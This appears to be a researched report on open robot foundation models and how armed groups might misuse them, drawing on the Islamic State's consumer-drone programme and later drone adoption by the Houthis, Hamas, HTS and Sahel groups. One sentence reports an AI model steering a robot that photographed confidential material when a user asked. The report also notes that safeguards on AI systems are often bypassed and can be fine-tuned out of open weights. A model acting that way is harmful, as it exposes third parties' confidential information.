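# Open robot foundation models and misuse by armed groups and other non-state actors

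## What is an open robot foundation model, and what does releasing one hand over?

A robot foundation model is a large neural network, trained on varied data, that can control robots across many tasks and, after adaptation, many robot bodies. A person gives an instruction such as "unload the truck", the robot's cameras capture the scene, and the network turns the instruction and the images into movement. For decades before these models, roboticists wrote or trained a separate controller for each job, such as stitching wounds or climbing stairs, according to *The Case for Physical AI Safety* by the Physical AI Safety Institute (PAISI), a nonprofit. The general-purpose models date from 2023, and several companies and universities have since put theirs online for anyone to download.

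"Anyone" includes non-state actors, which here means violent groups or individuals outside a government's forces: insurgents, terrorists, criminal organisations and lone attackers. (Diplomats also use the term for companies and charities.) Robot models are dual-use, meaning that they are intended for beneficial purposes but could also be put to harmful or military ones. Righetti and Boulanin (2026), in *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?*, argue that openness makes this problem worse in robotics, because the free papers, software and hardware designs that help students get started also help states and non-state actors who want robots for harm. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, see the immediate danger in machines already on the commercial market, since militaries do not yet use fully autonomous robots widely in combat.

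How much a release helps armed groups and other non-state actors depends on what it includes, and is hard to judge without knowing how the models are made.

### How a vision-language-action model is made

The most common kind of robot foundation model is the vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes images and a written instruction and outputs movement commands. Its developers start from a vision-language model, a network already trained by others on images and text from the web, which can answer questions about pictures. That network can connect the word "mug" with what mugs look like, but it can't direct a robot to pick one up.

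To train such a model, developers need demonstrations. A person steers a robot through a task by remote control (teleoperation) while a computer records the camera images, joint positions and commands. This is slow work that occupies a robot and an operator for every hour of data, and training takes a lot of data. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026), a survey of 89 works, puts the training data of π0, a model from the startup Physical Intelligence, at about 10,000 hours. OpenVLA, an open model from 2024, was trained on 970,000 recorded attempts from a collection pooled by 21 institutions. That collection spans 22 embodiments, or particular robot bodies with their sensors and motors. Training on a mix of bodies is a large part of why one network can control several of them.

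The developers then train the network further until its output matches what the human operators did. Put as a formula, the network estimates

p(next actions | camera images, instruction, state of the robot's joints)

where "next actions" usually means a short run of movements, a chunk, rather than a single one. Chunks help because a big network may manage only a few predictions a second, while a robot arm needs new commands many times a second.

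Developers get actions out of the network in two main ways. A language model writes text as tokens, which are word fragments from a fixed vocabulary, and the first VLAs output actions the same way. *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026) explains that engineers divide the range of each movement into intervals and assign each interval to one of the vocabulary's least-used tokens. OpenVLA produces seven such tokens per step: three for moving the hand, three for rotating it and one for the gripper. *Are Foundation Models the Route to Full-Stack Transfer in Robotics?* (2026) repeats a comparison of this method to "controlling your arm by verbally saying which muscles should contract". The method works but is slow. OpenVLA makes about six predictions a second on a high-end gaming graphics card.

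Most current general-purpose VLAs have moved to a separate action module, according to *Physical AI* (2026). This smaller network, often called an action expert, takes the vision-language model's internal features as input. Starting from random noise, it produces a chunk of smooth, continuous movement over several refinement steps. π0 works this way and can send a robot up to 50 commands a second.

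The same approach also works for robots that travel, though robot arms get most of the attention. Navigation VLAs output waypoints or speeds, which an ordinary controller carries out. Kadam and Parsa describe one, NavFoM, whose training covered four-legged robots, drones, wheeled robots and cars. *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) reviews work on flying robots.

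### How a world action model differs

A world action model predicts future video and the robot's actions together. Most begin with a network that generates video, so the starting knowledge is about how scenes change (cups tip, cloth folds) more than about what words mean. The formula gains a term:

p(future images, next actions | camera images, instruction)

*From World Models to World Action Models* (Zhang, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes world action models from plain world models, which predict what an action would lead to but need an added planner to control a robot. It also sorts the designs by how tightly they connect video and action. In the most literal design, one network generates images of the task going well and a second works out which movements would produce them, so a mistake in the imagined video becomes a mistake in the movement. Other designs take only the video network's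 internal features, generate video and action jointly, or use video prediction only as an extra training exercise.

Compared with VLAs, these models are better at physical dynamics but worse at language and reasoning, and their video networks are expensive to run. They bear on misuse because they can learn from video, which is plentiful, while teleoperation data is scarce. Kadam and Parsa cover DreamZero, a world action model that adapted to a new robot from 30 minutes of unstructured recordings. *Praxis-1 Is Now Available* (2026), from the video-AI company Runway, reports that web video worked as well as teleoperated robot video for the first stage of training. If results like these hold up outside the laboratories that reported them, teleoperation data, which outsiders find hardest to collect, will matter less. Docca's *Practice Makes Precise* (2026) describes new open world action models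 that NVIDIA also presented in November 2026.

### Degrees of openness

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review guided by more than 100 experts, sets out seven levels of openness for AI models in general, but four are enough for robot models.

| What the developer shares | What a recipient gets | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| A paper only | The design, the results and part of the training recipe | The trained model, most of its data, the means to train it, and everything a robot needs |
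| Hosted access | Use of the model on someone else's servers, sometimes with the option to adapt it | A copy of the model, the provider's continued consent, a robot body, integration, testing |
| Weights, usually with code to run and adapt them | A working copy to run, modify and pass on | The original training data, a robot body, data for that body, computing hardware, integration, testing |
| Weights, full code and training data | All of that, plus the means to study or rebuild the model | A robot body, data for that body, computing hardware, integration, testing |

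Papers on robot models often leave out basic details. Of the 43 works on robot manipulation that Kadam and Parsa tabulated, only 16 gave a single figure for the number of recorded robot attempts, and 11 left out the size of the model. The paper on Google's Gemini Robotics 1.5 names a mechanism for transferring skills from one robot body to another but does not describe its design. A well-funded laboratory can still learn a lot from such a paper, but an insurgent group seems unlikely to get much from it.

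Weights are a trained model's numerical parameters, and a model has open weights when its developer publishes them so that anyone can download, run and modify the model. Using the weights also requires a description of the network and code to run it, and *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) includes both in its definition of open weights. Robot releases tend to include more. When Physical Intelligence (2025) released π0, the package contained the base weights, code for running and fine-tuning them (training them further on a smaller set of data to adapt or change the model's behaviour), and several versions already adapted to two robot setups common in research laboratories. The listed contents did not include the company's own robot recordings. Many people would call such a release "open source", but the stricter definitions set out in *Reimagining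 Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) also require the training data.

Of the steps in the table, the move from hosted access to weights matters most for misuse. Someone who wants to use a model rather than understand or rebuild it doesn't need the original data, because fine-tuning starts from the finished weights. Publishing the data as well mostly helps researchers, although recordings from a similar robot would save some work for someone adapting the model.

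Releasing the weights is also permanent. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists five properties that distinguish downloadable weights: broader access, more room for customisation, the ability to run and adapt the model locally, no way to withdraw access and no way to monitor use. A website can take a model down, which deters casual users, but people who saved copies still have them. A developer who later finds a flaw can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it. Users can also remove any safeguards by fine-tuning the model or deleting the code that enforces them.

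### What the download leaves out

Someone who has just downloaded π0 has several gigabytes of numbers and no robot. The missing pieces vary a good deal in difficulty.

Computing hardware is probably the easiest part to obtain. OpenVLA needs about 15 gigabytes of memory and runs on one gaming graphics card. SmolVLA, a much smaller model, is designed for consumer graphics cards and even ordinary processors. Runway lists supported hardware for its far larger Praxis-1, ranging from data-centre chips to a workstation card and a computer that fits on the robot.

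Data for a particular robot takes more effort to get. Physical Intelligence found that 1 to 20 hours of recordings from the user's own robot were enough to fine-tune π0 for a variety of tasks, and several works in Kadam and Parsa's survey adapted a model to a new task with about 50 demonstrations. Both amounts are tiny compared with 10,000 hours, but someone still has to own a working robot, set it up for remote control, perform the task well many times and record the demonstrations in the right format. A new task may require a new set of demonstrations.

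The user also has to integrate the model with the robot by mounting the cameras, connecting the model's output to the motors, and supplying a low-level controller that carries out the commands. Physical Intelligence provides example code for this, but warned that the versions it had already adapted for one of the two laboratory setups might be quite sensitive to how the robot was arranged. The company wrote of the whole release that π0 "may or may not work for you".

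A released model still needs testing, which is easy to underrate when its published scores are high. OpenVLA and π0 both succeed on more than 90% of tasks in LIBERO, a widely used simulated test, but when researchers moved the objects slightly from their training positions, both fell to 0%. The weights don't come with knowledge of how the model will behave on a particular robot in particular surroundings, so users have to test it there and collect more data where it fails.

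### Where the model runs, and who can watch

Engineers have good reason to keep a robot's computing close to it, because a distant server adds delay and the connection can drop in the middle of a movement. PAISI points out that self-driving cars plan and act with on-board computers for these reasons. It expects other robots to do the same, which would make them harder to secure against malicious use.

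Every vision-language-action model in Kadam and Parsa's comparison whose developers named the hardware ran on a single desktop or data-centre graphics processor or on Google's cloud chips. Computers built into the robot ran only the small part of systems that were divided in two. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) also notes that many robot foundation models are too large to run fully on the robot and depend on the cloud. The delay from running a model elsewhere has been manageable. π0 took 73 milliseconds to produce a chunk of actions on board and 86 from a separate machine over Wi-Fi, and one navigation system tolerated delays of up to six seconds by keeping a small helper network on the robot.

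A developer cannot monitor a model running on a user's own hardware, whether that is a desktop computer or a chip inside the robot. With a hosted service, the instructions and camera images pass through the provider's servers, so the provider can tie them to an account, block a request or close the account. Attackers still get past the safeguards of AI systems at a high rate, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and PAISI cites an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude, steering a robot, photographed confidential material when a user asked. But a provider that notices abuse can act on it. After a download, the developer knows only what users choose to share. Physical Intelligence, for example, invited feedback on π0 by email and through the code-hosting site GitHub. Praxis-1 is available both as a hosted service and as a download, so a user blocked from the service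 could download the weights instead.

### Why consumer drones are the precedent

Open robot models are only a few years old, so any record of how armed groups take up such a technology has to come from something older. Consumer drones are the natural choice. Camera drones are also robots, and companies designed them for photographers and hobbyists and sold them in ordinary shops. Enthusiasts freely shared software, designs and advice, and armed groups then bought the same products and adapted them. The comparison is imperfect. An open model gives an armed group less to start with, because a shop-bought drone flies within minutes of leaving the box, while a robot model is one component of a machine that somebody still has to assemble and train. But a model is also harder to keep from the group, because it is an easily copied file, whereas a seller can refuse to ship a drone.

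## How did the Islamic State build a drone force from consumer products?

The Islamic State, the jihadist organisation that ruled large parts of Syria and Iraq from 2014, first used consumer drones for filming. By early 2017 it was bombing soldiers with them every day. Other groups had been trying to build drone forces for twenty years, with little success. The Islamic State's programme is better documented than any comparable one because investigators later recovered some of the drones, along with mission forms, shopping lists and payment records.

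### Earlier attempts

*Remotely Piloted Innovation* (Rassler, 2016) reviews thirteen one-off cases and four longer-running programmes. In the earliest case, the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo tested remote-control helicopters in 1993 and 1994 as a way to spread nerve gas. The helicopters crashed, and the sect apparently used trucks instead.

Hezbollah, the Lebanese movement backed by Iran, got furthest. In 1997 it intercepted poorly encrypted or unencrypted video from Israeli surveillance drones and ambushed a commando raid, killing at least twelve Israelis. It probably started its own drone programme soon afterwards. In 2004 it flew a drone over northern Israel for 15 to 30 minutes, and in the 2006 war it launched at least three more, one of them reportedly carrying about 30 kilograms of explosives. Israel reportedly shot down all three. Most of Hezbollah's aircraft were modified Iranian military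 models, so its record mainly shows what a group can do with state support.

Hamas, the Palestinian group, lagged behind. In 2003 its supporters debated model aircraft on internet forums and noted that small planes carry very little, big ones need a runway, and the pilot loses control at a distance. A few weeks later, according to Israeli television, Hamas announced in a leaflet that Israel had killed six of its men as they assembled a drone. In 2005 Israeli intelligence broke up a cell around an engineer who had allegedly emailed know-how to Gaza from a drone company in the United Arab Emirates. Israel bombed Hamas drone facilities in 2012. As of October 2016, Rassler knew of no lethal Hamas drone attack.

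The American cases were smaller still. In 2002 three men bought an autopilot and video equipment in the United States for Lashkar-e-Taiba, a Pakistani militant group, and courts later convicted all three. Rezwan Ferdaus, who had studied physics, planned in 2011 to fly explosive-laden model jets into the Pentagon and the Capitol. His supposed al-Qaeda contacts were FBI agents, and a model-aircraft expert estimated that the planes could carry less than half the load he planned. He was sentenced to seventeen years in prison. El Mehdi Semlali Fathi, arrested in 2014, had only talked about bombing with toy planes. News outlets reported a drone plot, but prosecutors charged him with perjury in an immigration matter.

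Rassler gives three reasons why these plots achieved so little: the limited range, endurance and carrying capacity of commercial aircraft, the plotters' own choices, and the countermeasures of states. Judging from the cases, a fourth was probably that model aircraft were hard to fly. Most of the plotters were trying to learn to build and fly them while preparing an attack.

### From filming to bombing

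In January 2013 the Chinese company DJI unveiled the Phantom, a ready-to-fly camera drone with four rotors (a quadcopter). Gettinger (2016), in *Drones Operating in Syria and Iraq*, dates the first evidence that the Islamic State had Phantoms to a video the group released in August 2014. He also identified three hobby aeroplanes that the group used, with list prices of $111 to $179, compared with $1,199 for a Phantom. Gettinger worked from social media images that nobody had independently verified. They are decent evidence of which models the group flew but poor evidence of how many.

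At first the drones filmed battles for propaganda and scouted enemy positions. Later, operators also used the drones' video to guide suicide drivers through the streets of Mosul by radio or phone and to help mortar crews correct their aim.

The Islamic State was planning to arm its drones well before it succeeded. The Combating Terrorism Center (2017), a research centre at the US Military Academy, analysed 21 documents from 2015 that a researcher had collected in Mosul. They included a printed form on which operators could tick one of six mission types, two of which were forms of attack. Conflict Armament Research, which traces weapons in war zones, documented a drone workshop in the Iraqi city of Ramadi and concluded that the group was experimenting with armed drones by February 2016.

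The first deaths from an Islamic State drone came in October 2016, when Kurdish soldiers brought one down and took it back to their base to inspect it. A bomb hidden inside killed two of them. This kind of booby trap could only work until soldiers learned to leave downed drones alone. The more important method emerged three months later, when the US military reported on 12 January 2017 that quadcopters were dropping small munitions on Iraqi forces in Mosul. On 24 January the group published a video showing a series of these attacks.

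The size of the campaign is harder to determine. *The Islamic State and Drones* (Rassler, 2018), the fullest study of the programme, collects counts from very different sources.

| When | Figure | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | About one drone a day | A representative of the US-led coalition |
| One day in the battle for Mosul | About 70 drones in 24 hours, with 12 overhead at one point | General Raymond Thomas, head of US Special Operations Command, in a speech in May 2017 |
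| Around spring 2017 | 60 to more than 100 bombing attacks a month | Articles by the websites Bellingcat and Motherboard |
| June 2017 | 15 or 16 attacks a day on one stretch of front near Raqqa | A soldier fighting there |
| September 2017 | Seven reported sightings in the month | The *Los Angeles Times* |

These figures measure different things. Thomas counted drones in the air, and some of the 70 may only have been filming. He gave no method and no exact date ("early 2017" is Rassler's addition), though he was in a position to know. He said the Iraqi advance nearly came to a halt that day. The monthly range is for attacks, but both of its source articles appeared in February 2017, so it fits the start of the campaign better than the spring peak to which Rassler applies it. The Outline's *ISIS has built a drone program out of GoPros and hobbyist UAVs* gave a lower rate in early 2017, with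 more than 80 drones on attack flights in two months. The group probably carried out at least a few attacks a day for several months, with occasional days that were far worse.

The casualty figures are less complete, and nobody seems to have kept a systematic count. Military officials believed that the bombs had killed more than a dozen people, and Rassler puts the injured at dozens more. Yet a surgeon in Mosul estimated in February 2017 that one hospital was receiving at least ten patients a day with wounds from drone attacks, or about 300 a month at that rate. Either the surgeon was describing an unusually bad period or the official totals missed many civilians. Even the higher figure is small for a battle the size of Mosul, and much of the effect was psychological. One resident said, "You can't leave the house without checking the sky every single second."

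### What made it work

In *Understanding Terrorist Innovation*, Dass (2026) treats drone adoption as a tactical innovation that depends on both a group's own character and outside conditions that enable adoption. The Islamic State had advantages in both respects.

The Islamic State's outside help came from the product itself. Ferdaus needed a long runway and would have had to control an overloaded model jet at high speed. A quadcopter can take off from a rooftop and hover while its pilot looks through the camera, and DJI's engineers had already solved the hard problem of keeping it stable. The drone kept itself stable, but a person still chose where it went and what it did. One US general described the group's use of several drones at once as almost a swarm, but separate pilots were probably steering them. As of July 2018, Rassler knew of no demonstrated case in which the group had used an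 autonomous or pre-programmed drone.

The Islamic State ran its drone programme through a bureaucracy. Its mission forms carried the name of a brigade that answered to a Committee of Military Manufacturing and Development, which had its own aviation section. On the four-page form, operators recorded who had taken part and where, completed checklists for the aircraft and the toolbox, and noted whether the mission had succeeded. The two completed forms in the collection came from different Iraqi provinces and both recorded training flights, one of which reached about eight kilometres from the launch point. In October 2015 a provincial governor wrote to the committee asking it to give his aviation brigade whatever it needed. The Combating Terrorism Center warns that the collection's 21 documents are probably a tiny fraction of what existed, but the use of standard forms for training flights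 suggests that the group expected to train many people.

The group ran weapons production the same way. Field investigators who visited its factories around Mosul in 2016 found several sites making parts to common specifications under a central authority, and inspectors approved the finished goods. This let the group supply munitions for hundreds of drone attacks, whereas a cell working in a garage might have supplied enough for only a handful.

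Rassler calls the group's control of territory a critical factor in its drone programme. Holding cities for years gave it factories, machine tools, captured explosives and open ground where pilots could practise. His earlier study supports this, because all four groups that he credited with a real drone programme in 2016 controlled land in the Levant. Territory also drew recruits from abroad, some with useful skills. A Tunisian worked on drone development, and two Bangladeshis appear in the 21 documents, although the centre had found only three Bangladeshis in more than 4,500 of the group's personnel records. That could be coincidence, but one of the group's main buyers was also Bangladeshi.

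### The purchasing network

Siful Haque Sujan ran an IT business from Cardiff that sold till systems to restaurants and shops. According to the FBI, he travelled to Raqqa in mid-2014 and became a computing and weapons specialist for the Islamic State. His British companies kept trading, and between October 2014 and August 2015 he and his associates used them to order drone parts, rocket parts and counter-surveillance equipment from at least nine firms in the United States and Canada.

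The buyers paid mostly through PayPal and wrote to suppliers under invented Western names. In July 2015 they registered a second company whose directors, "David Soren" and "Peter Soren", did not exist. Conflict Armament Research's *Red Flags and Choke Points* (2020) notes that the British company register did not check whether directors were real. Many of the goods went to the address of a small mobile phone shop in Şanlıurfa, a Turkish city about an hour's drive from a border crossing that the Islamic State held. One of the brothers who ran the shop denied selling to the group or knowing Sujan.

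Sellers could have noticed that some of the purchases were unusual. On one day in March 2015, Sujan placed the same order for drone parts with the same company twelve times, for a total of more than $16,000, and had every parcel sent to Şanlıurfa. A luxury car-hire firm in Istanbul paid an $18,000 bill for motorised camera mounts. A few checks worked. One seller cancelled an order because the delivery address didn't match the PayPal account, and Turkish officials stopped a shipment of rocket electronics. Conflict Armament Research found no sign that any supplier knew who the customer was.

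A coalition airstrike killed Sujan near Raqqa on 10 December 2015. Within days, police in Britain and Bangladesh arrested people connected with the companies, and federal agents in Maryland arrested Mohamed Elshinawy, who had received more than $8,000 from the network to carry out an attack in the United States. Elshinawy had bought no drones, but most of what outsiders know about the network's purchases comes from a record included in the evidence at his trial.

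Spanish police allege that Sujan's brother rebuilt the business after the arrests through a new company in Spain, using the same suppliers and contacts, and sent drones and parts to Syria. They arrested him in September 2017. Bangladeshi police arrested eleven people the same day, and Danish police arrested a man the next day on suspicion of shipping drones and infrared cameras through Turkey. In 2020 a Spanish court convicted the brother of sending money for the planned attack in the United States.

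The evidence that this network supplied the bombers over Mosul is weak. An FBI agent told Rassler that the 2014 and 2015 purchases were probably meant for a project to counter American drones, and few details of the later shipments are public. The quadcopters themselves give clearer evidence of their origin. Conflict Armament Research examined 28 that Iraqi forces had captured and traced seven to distributors in Kuwait, Lebanon, Singapore, Turkey and Uzbekistan. One had been in a batch of 150 that went to a company in Dubai, which sold them singly, for cash, from a small electronics shop and kept no record of the buyers. Rassler compared the sellers of an earlier set of nine traced drones with Sujan's and found no overlap. One of the nine came from an Indian website in August 2016. Somebody activated it that November, apparently in Britain, and it reached Tal Afar in northern Iraq soon afterwards.

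The Islamic State probably had several supply lines, and the best documented may not have been the most important. The known purchases involved at least 16 companies in at least seven countries. The front companies mattered most for unusual parts, because the specialist firms that sell them may question buyers. To get an ordinary camera drone, the group needed little more than someone willing to buy it in a shop.

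### What the group bought, copied and invented

The group bought its quadcopters, many of its hobby airframes and cameras, and much of its radio equipment. According to documents from Mosul, it spent thousands of dollars a month on drone equipment, a trivial sum for an organisation that collected taxes.

The Islamic State copied a good deal from others. Its workshops based their aeroplanes on hobby models. The bombing quadcopter also had a precedent. A video from August 2016 appears to show Hezbollah dropping two small bombs from a modified commercial drone in Syria. The Islamic State may have reached the idea independently, since its own forms listed bombing as a mission in 2015.

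The Islamic State's technical inventions were modest. A drone-industry specialist told the Combating Terrorism Center that the equipment on the group's lists was something a "sophisticated high schooler could put together". The group's originality was in its organisation. It found a cheap, repeatable way to adapt consumer drones, trained enough pilots, and routinely flew the drones alongside suicide drivers and mortars.

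The group's more ambitious projects failed. In August 2015 "David Soren" bought plans for a jet engine, apparently for a large, fast drone, from an American company that serves advanced model-aircraft hobbyists. In 2017 a clearance team found a finished engine of a somewhat different design in a Mosul hospital complex, and its condition suggested that technicians had tried and failed to start it. Conflict Armament Research has found no evidence that such a drone ever flew.

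During 2015 the group also tried to commission a camera system that would spot and follow flying objects, possibly as the basis for an automatic anti-aircraft weapon. A front company hired suppliers of machine-vision software and hardware in North America and Asia, telling them that it wanted to track weather balloons and, later, crop-spraying aircraft. Some suppliers grew suspicious and ended their contracts early, and there is no evidence that anyone completed the system. Of everything the group attempted, this comes closest to what a robot model does, because it required software that could interpret camera images. The group couldn't write that software itself, so it had to rely on outside suppliers who could quit.

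Open software seems to have played little part in the programme's success. The quadcopters ran DJI's own closed software, and the centre's account of the captured shopping lists mentions hardware but no open-source program. The home-built aeroplanes may have used open-source autopilots, which hobbyists often fit to such planes. The mission forms had a space for waypoint coordinates, which might indicate an autopilot or just record the pilot's route. The group did benefit from openness in a looser sense, since it could buy hobbyist designs online and used channels on the messaging app Telegram to ask sympathetic engineers for advice.

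### Why it declined

By September 2017 reported sightings of the group's drones had dropped to seven in a month. By then Iraqi forces had retaken Mosul, and the group was losing Raqqa. Over the summer American aircraft had destroyed drone depots, workshops and pilot schools and killed eight commanders who, according to US officials, obtained, armed and distributed the drones. The Pentagon had started an urgent $700 million programme to counter drones, and troops now expected attacks from the air. DJI had also added no-fly zones to its software over much of Iraq and Syria.

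Of these causes, the loss of territory and the air strikes best fit the timing of the decline. They removed the workshops, training grounds and experienced people at the same time. The first round of arrests, in December 2015, came more than a year before the bombing campaign and did not prevent it. The second came on 22 September 2017, when the drones had already almost vanished. DJI's no-fly zones were in the news by late April 2017, but the soldier near Raqqa was still counting 15 or 16 attacks a day in June. Jamming and other defences probably helped too, but nobody has published figures showing how much.

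Purchasing was easier to sustain than the rest of the drone program. Conflict Armament Research notes that the group's supply chains did not depend on holding territory, and that its remaining cells in Iraq and Syria became more active in 2020. The technique had also spread by then. Iraqi units were dropping munitions from their own drones by April 2017, and in October 2017 Mexican authorities arrested four men who had a rifle and a commercial drone rigged with an explosive.

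## Why did some armed groups advance quickly with drones while others stalled?

Other armed groups saw what the Islamic State had done with shop-bought drones, and most of them could buy the same ones. Their results have varied widely. The Houthis in Yemen have used drones to hit Tel Aviv. Within twenty months of their first drone attack, Tuareg rebels in Mali launched about 25 drones in one operation, while the region's most active jihadist group has tried nothing new with drones for over a year. People acting alone have made very little progress.

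### Does drone use move in bursts?

A thesis published in March 2025 argues that terrorist drone use moves in long plateaus broken by short bursts of change, a pattern it takes from the theory of punctuated equilibrium in evolutionary biology. In this account, the first plateau ran from the 1990s to 2014, when groups experimented and mostly failed, and the Islamic State's programme was the burst that ended it. From 2018, other groups copied the Islamic State's methods without adding much. The thesis predicts that the war in Ukraine will end this second plateau, because anyone can watch two armies use cheap drones in huge numbers and over long distances.

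The dataset covering the most years gives the thesis mixed support. *Still Aiming at the Harder Targets* (Haugstvedt, 2024) counts 1,122 armed drone attacks by violent non-state groups between 2006 and 2023, using news reports, databases and social media. It shows the 2017 burst, with 252 attacks that year, almost all of them from the defence of Mosul and Raqqa. The count fell to 35 in 2018 and then rose unevenly to 265 in 2023, a more than sevenfold increase during the supposed plateau.

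The thesis calls the Houthis a rare exception, but they were the most active group in Haugstvedt's data, with 431 attacks compared with 257 for the Islamic State. This is awkward for a claim about a general pattern. A defender could answer that the thesis concerns methods rather than numbers, and that most groups were still dropping small bombs from quadcopters as the Islamic State had, but this only works if one leaves out the Houthis.

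The forecast of faster growth has proved more accurate. *What's driving conflict today?* (2025), by ACLED, an organisation that tracks political violence worldwide, counts 469 non-state armed groups that had used drones in attacks at least once in five years. Of these, 58 did so for the first time in 2025. Groups in Mali and Burkina Faso and at least one Mexican cartel now fly FPV drones, which are small, fast and steered by a pilot who sees through the drone's camera. Both armies in Ukraine use them in large numbers.

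The thesis that armed groups change in bursts is hard to disprove because nobody has defined how much change counts as a burst. It also describes armed groups as a whole and does little to explain why one group advances while its neighbour doesn't.

### What research on adoption predicts

Political scientists studied a similar question before drones were common. In *Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations*, Horowitz asked why some terrorist groups took up suicide bombing and others did not. He argued that adoption depends on how much money a new way of fighting takes and how much an organisation has to change to use it. Suicide bombing was cheap, but groups had to recruit and train people differently. Established organisations such as the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA did not adopt it, while young religious groups often did.

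Horowitz also stressed contact between groups. In the 1990s al-Qaeda had money, weapons and committed members, but Osama bin Laden still sent operatives to learn from Hezbollah, despite deep religious differences. Al-Qaeda needed tacit knowledge, which is practical skill that is hard to write down and that people learn by doing or from each other.

In *The spread of military innovations*, Gilli and Gilli re-examined the same case and concluded that, with problems in the research design corrected, it does not support Horowitz's theory. They put more weight on incentives, because groups facing a technologically superior enemy have a strong reason to look for a way around its advantage. In an exchange published by H-Diplo/ISSF, they also objected to measuring a group's flexibility by its age and proposed using its size instead.

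Both sides could be partly right about drones. Many groups have started using them, which incentives would explain, since most of these groups face an army with aircraft and have none of their own. Limited capacity would explain why so few have got far.

In *The Empirical Determinants of Violent Nonstate Actor Drone Adoption*, Chávez and Swed studied which armed groups adopted drones, using data on 998 groups from 1995 to 2019. Ties to other groups were the strongest predictor of adoption. Groups were also more likely to adopt drones if they had Iranian sponsorship, trafficked drugs or attacked more intensively. This is the best statistical evidence available, but it covers only whether a group started a drone programme, which is easier than running a good one. Ties to other groups can also bring parts, money or the idea of using drones, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of skill.

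### Groups with help from a state

The Houthis, who control Yemen's capital and much of its north, have had the most help. Iran's Revolutionary Guards supplied drone designs, technical assistance and training, and the Houthis bought further components on the world market. In 2018 they claimed to have attacked Dubai's airport, about 1,200 kilometres away. They are the only source for that claim, but a UN panel later estimated that the drone in question could fly 1,500 kilometres. By February 2024 the US Defense Intelligence Agency put the range of the group's main Iranian-supplied models at between 900 and 2,500 kilometres. That July a drone from Yemen killed one person in Tel Aviv.

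No group without a sponsor has come close to this. Haugstvedt attributes 53.9% of all recorded attacks to groups with ties to Iran. Seldon, in *New Research Compares How Terrorist Groups and Cartels Are Using Drones*, reports on a more recent study whose researchers found that Iran-backed groups had progressed furthest, while terrorist groups without a sponsor looked more like Mexican cartels, with commercial drones, improvised changes and loose supply chains.

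Sponsorship has not made attacks reliable. In the largest attack in Haugstvedt's data, the Houthis sent 17 drones against a Saudi military base in 2021, and defenders reportedly shot down all of them. Across all groups, about half of the attacks reached their target.

Hamas combined Iranian support with its own engineering and commercial products. On 7 October 2023 it used small commercial drones to knock out much of Israel's surveillance and communications along the Gaza border, which delayed the army's response while fighters broke through. It also launched 35 drones of its own design, named after Mohammed Zouari, a Tunisian engineer who had led its drone work until his assassination in 2016. The commercial drones mattered so much because Hamas used them at the start of a carefully planned surprise ground assault. Ukraine's military intelligence chief later suggested that Hamas's methods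 resembled Russia's, hinting at Russian training. He had an obvious interest in saying so, and Hamas could have learned the same methods from videos of the war in Ukraine.

Hay'at Tahrir al-Sham (HTS), the Islamist group that overthrew the Syrian government in December 2024, advanced with less outside help. It governed the province of Idlib for years and used the time to set up a specialised drone unit and workshops, where it made parts with 3D printers. During its final offensive it flew FPV drones and longer-range types against government forces. According to reports in late 2024, Ukrainian intelligence had supplied the group with about 150 FPV drones and 20 experienced operators, presumably to hurt a Russian ally.

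If those reports are right, the operators probably helped more than the drones. A shipment of 150 was tiny, given that Ukraine's own forces were acquiring at least 50,000 FPV drones a month by that spring. Twenty operators with recent combat experience could teach a whole unit. But HTS already had the unit and the workshops, so the Ukrainians would have sped up an existing programme, and the offensive might well have succeeded without them.

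Some sponsors are less visible. In Sudan, the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces get their drones through networks linked to the United Arab Emirates, according to The Independent's *Drones are making Sudan's war even deadlier for civilians* (2026).

### West African groups

West Africa is the closest thing to a controlled comparison, because several groups in neighbouring countries took up drones within a few years of each other and against similarly weak defences. *AI-Enabled Purple Teaming for Counter-Drone Security in Sahel* (Lyammouri and Milnes, 2026) analyses 245 incidents in seven countries between September 2023 and early July 2026.

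| Group | First known drone attack | Progress by mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| JNIM, an al-Qaeda affiliate | September 2023 | FPV drones by February 2025 and operations across several borders by June 2025, then nothing new |
| Azawad Liberation Front (FLA), Tuareg separatists in Mali | July 2024, by a predecessor coalition | A dedicated drone unit, precise FPV attacks and one launch of about 25 drones |
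| Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP) | December 2024 | Several drones at once, combined with mortars and ground assaults |
| Islamic State Sahel Province (ISSP) | January 2026 | Drones in an assault on Niger's main air base, though accounts differ on whether they attacked or only scouted |

JNIM started first and has attacked most often, but the FLA moved through the same stages faster. JNIM mostly drops explosives from drones that fly back for another mission. Lyammouri and Milnes interpret this as a way to keep attacking often without using up its drones. JNIM may also look stalled because it has little reason to try anything harder. Defenders tried to stop the drones in only ten of the 245 cases, so the simplest method still works.

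The FLA's biggest operation was on 11 March 2026, when it sent about 25 drones in two waves against a military camp at Gao airport. The group reportedly used 18 pilots, so people were still doing most of the flying, and the "swarm" described in reports at the time was only a large coordinated launch. A Russian air-defence system reportedly shot down 12 of the drones, and satellite images taken the next day showed no major damage. The attack achieved little, but its organisation was well ahead of anything else in the region.

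Lyammouri and Milnes estimate that an operation like this takes roughly 8,600 hours of training, 180 practice drones and a team of about 54 people, and that the FLA may have begun preparing in July 2024. They adjusted Ukrainian training data for conditions in the Sahel, so their estimates assume that the FLA trained more or less as Ukrainians do. If the group skipped steps or recruited people who could already fly, the true numbers could be much lower. The figure of 18 pilots comes from a journalist's social media post.

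The same authors argue that a shortage of drones, rather than a lack of ability, holds these groups back. The groups can carry out each advanced method but rarely repeat it, and they have neither the industry nor the state sponsor needed for mass supply. Ukraine, by comparison, produced an estimated 2.2 million drones in 2024. However, *AI-Enabled Purple Teaming* attributes the limited use of drones in the joint FLA and JNIM assault on the city of Kidal in April 2026, where the FLA's footage showed only four drone strikes, to a shortage of operators and unreliable equipment as well as supply. This broader explanation seems more convincing, because the authors estimate that a group goes through about ten practice drones for every pilot it trains, so a group short of drones will soon be short of pilots too.

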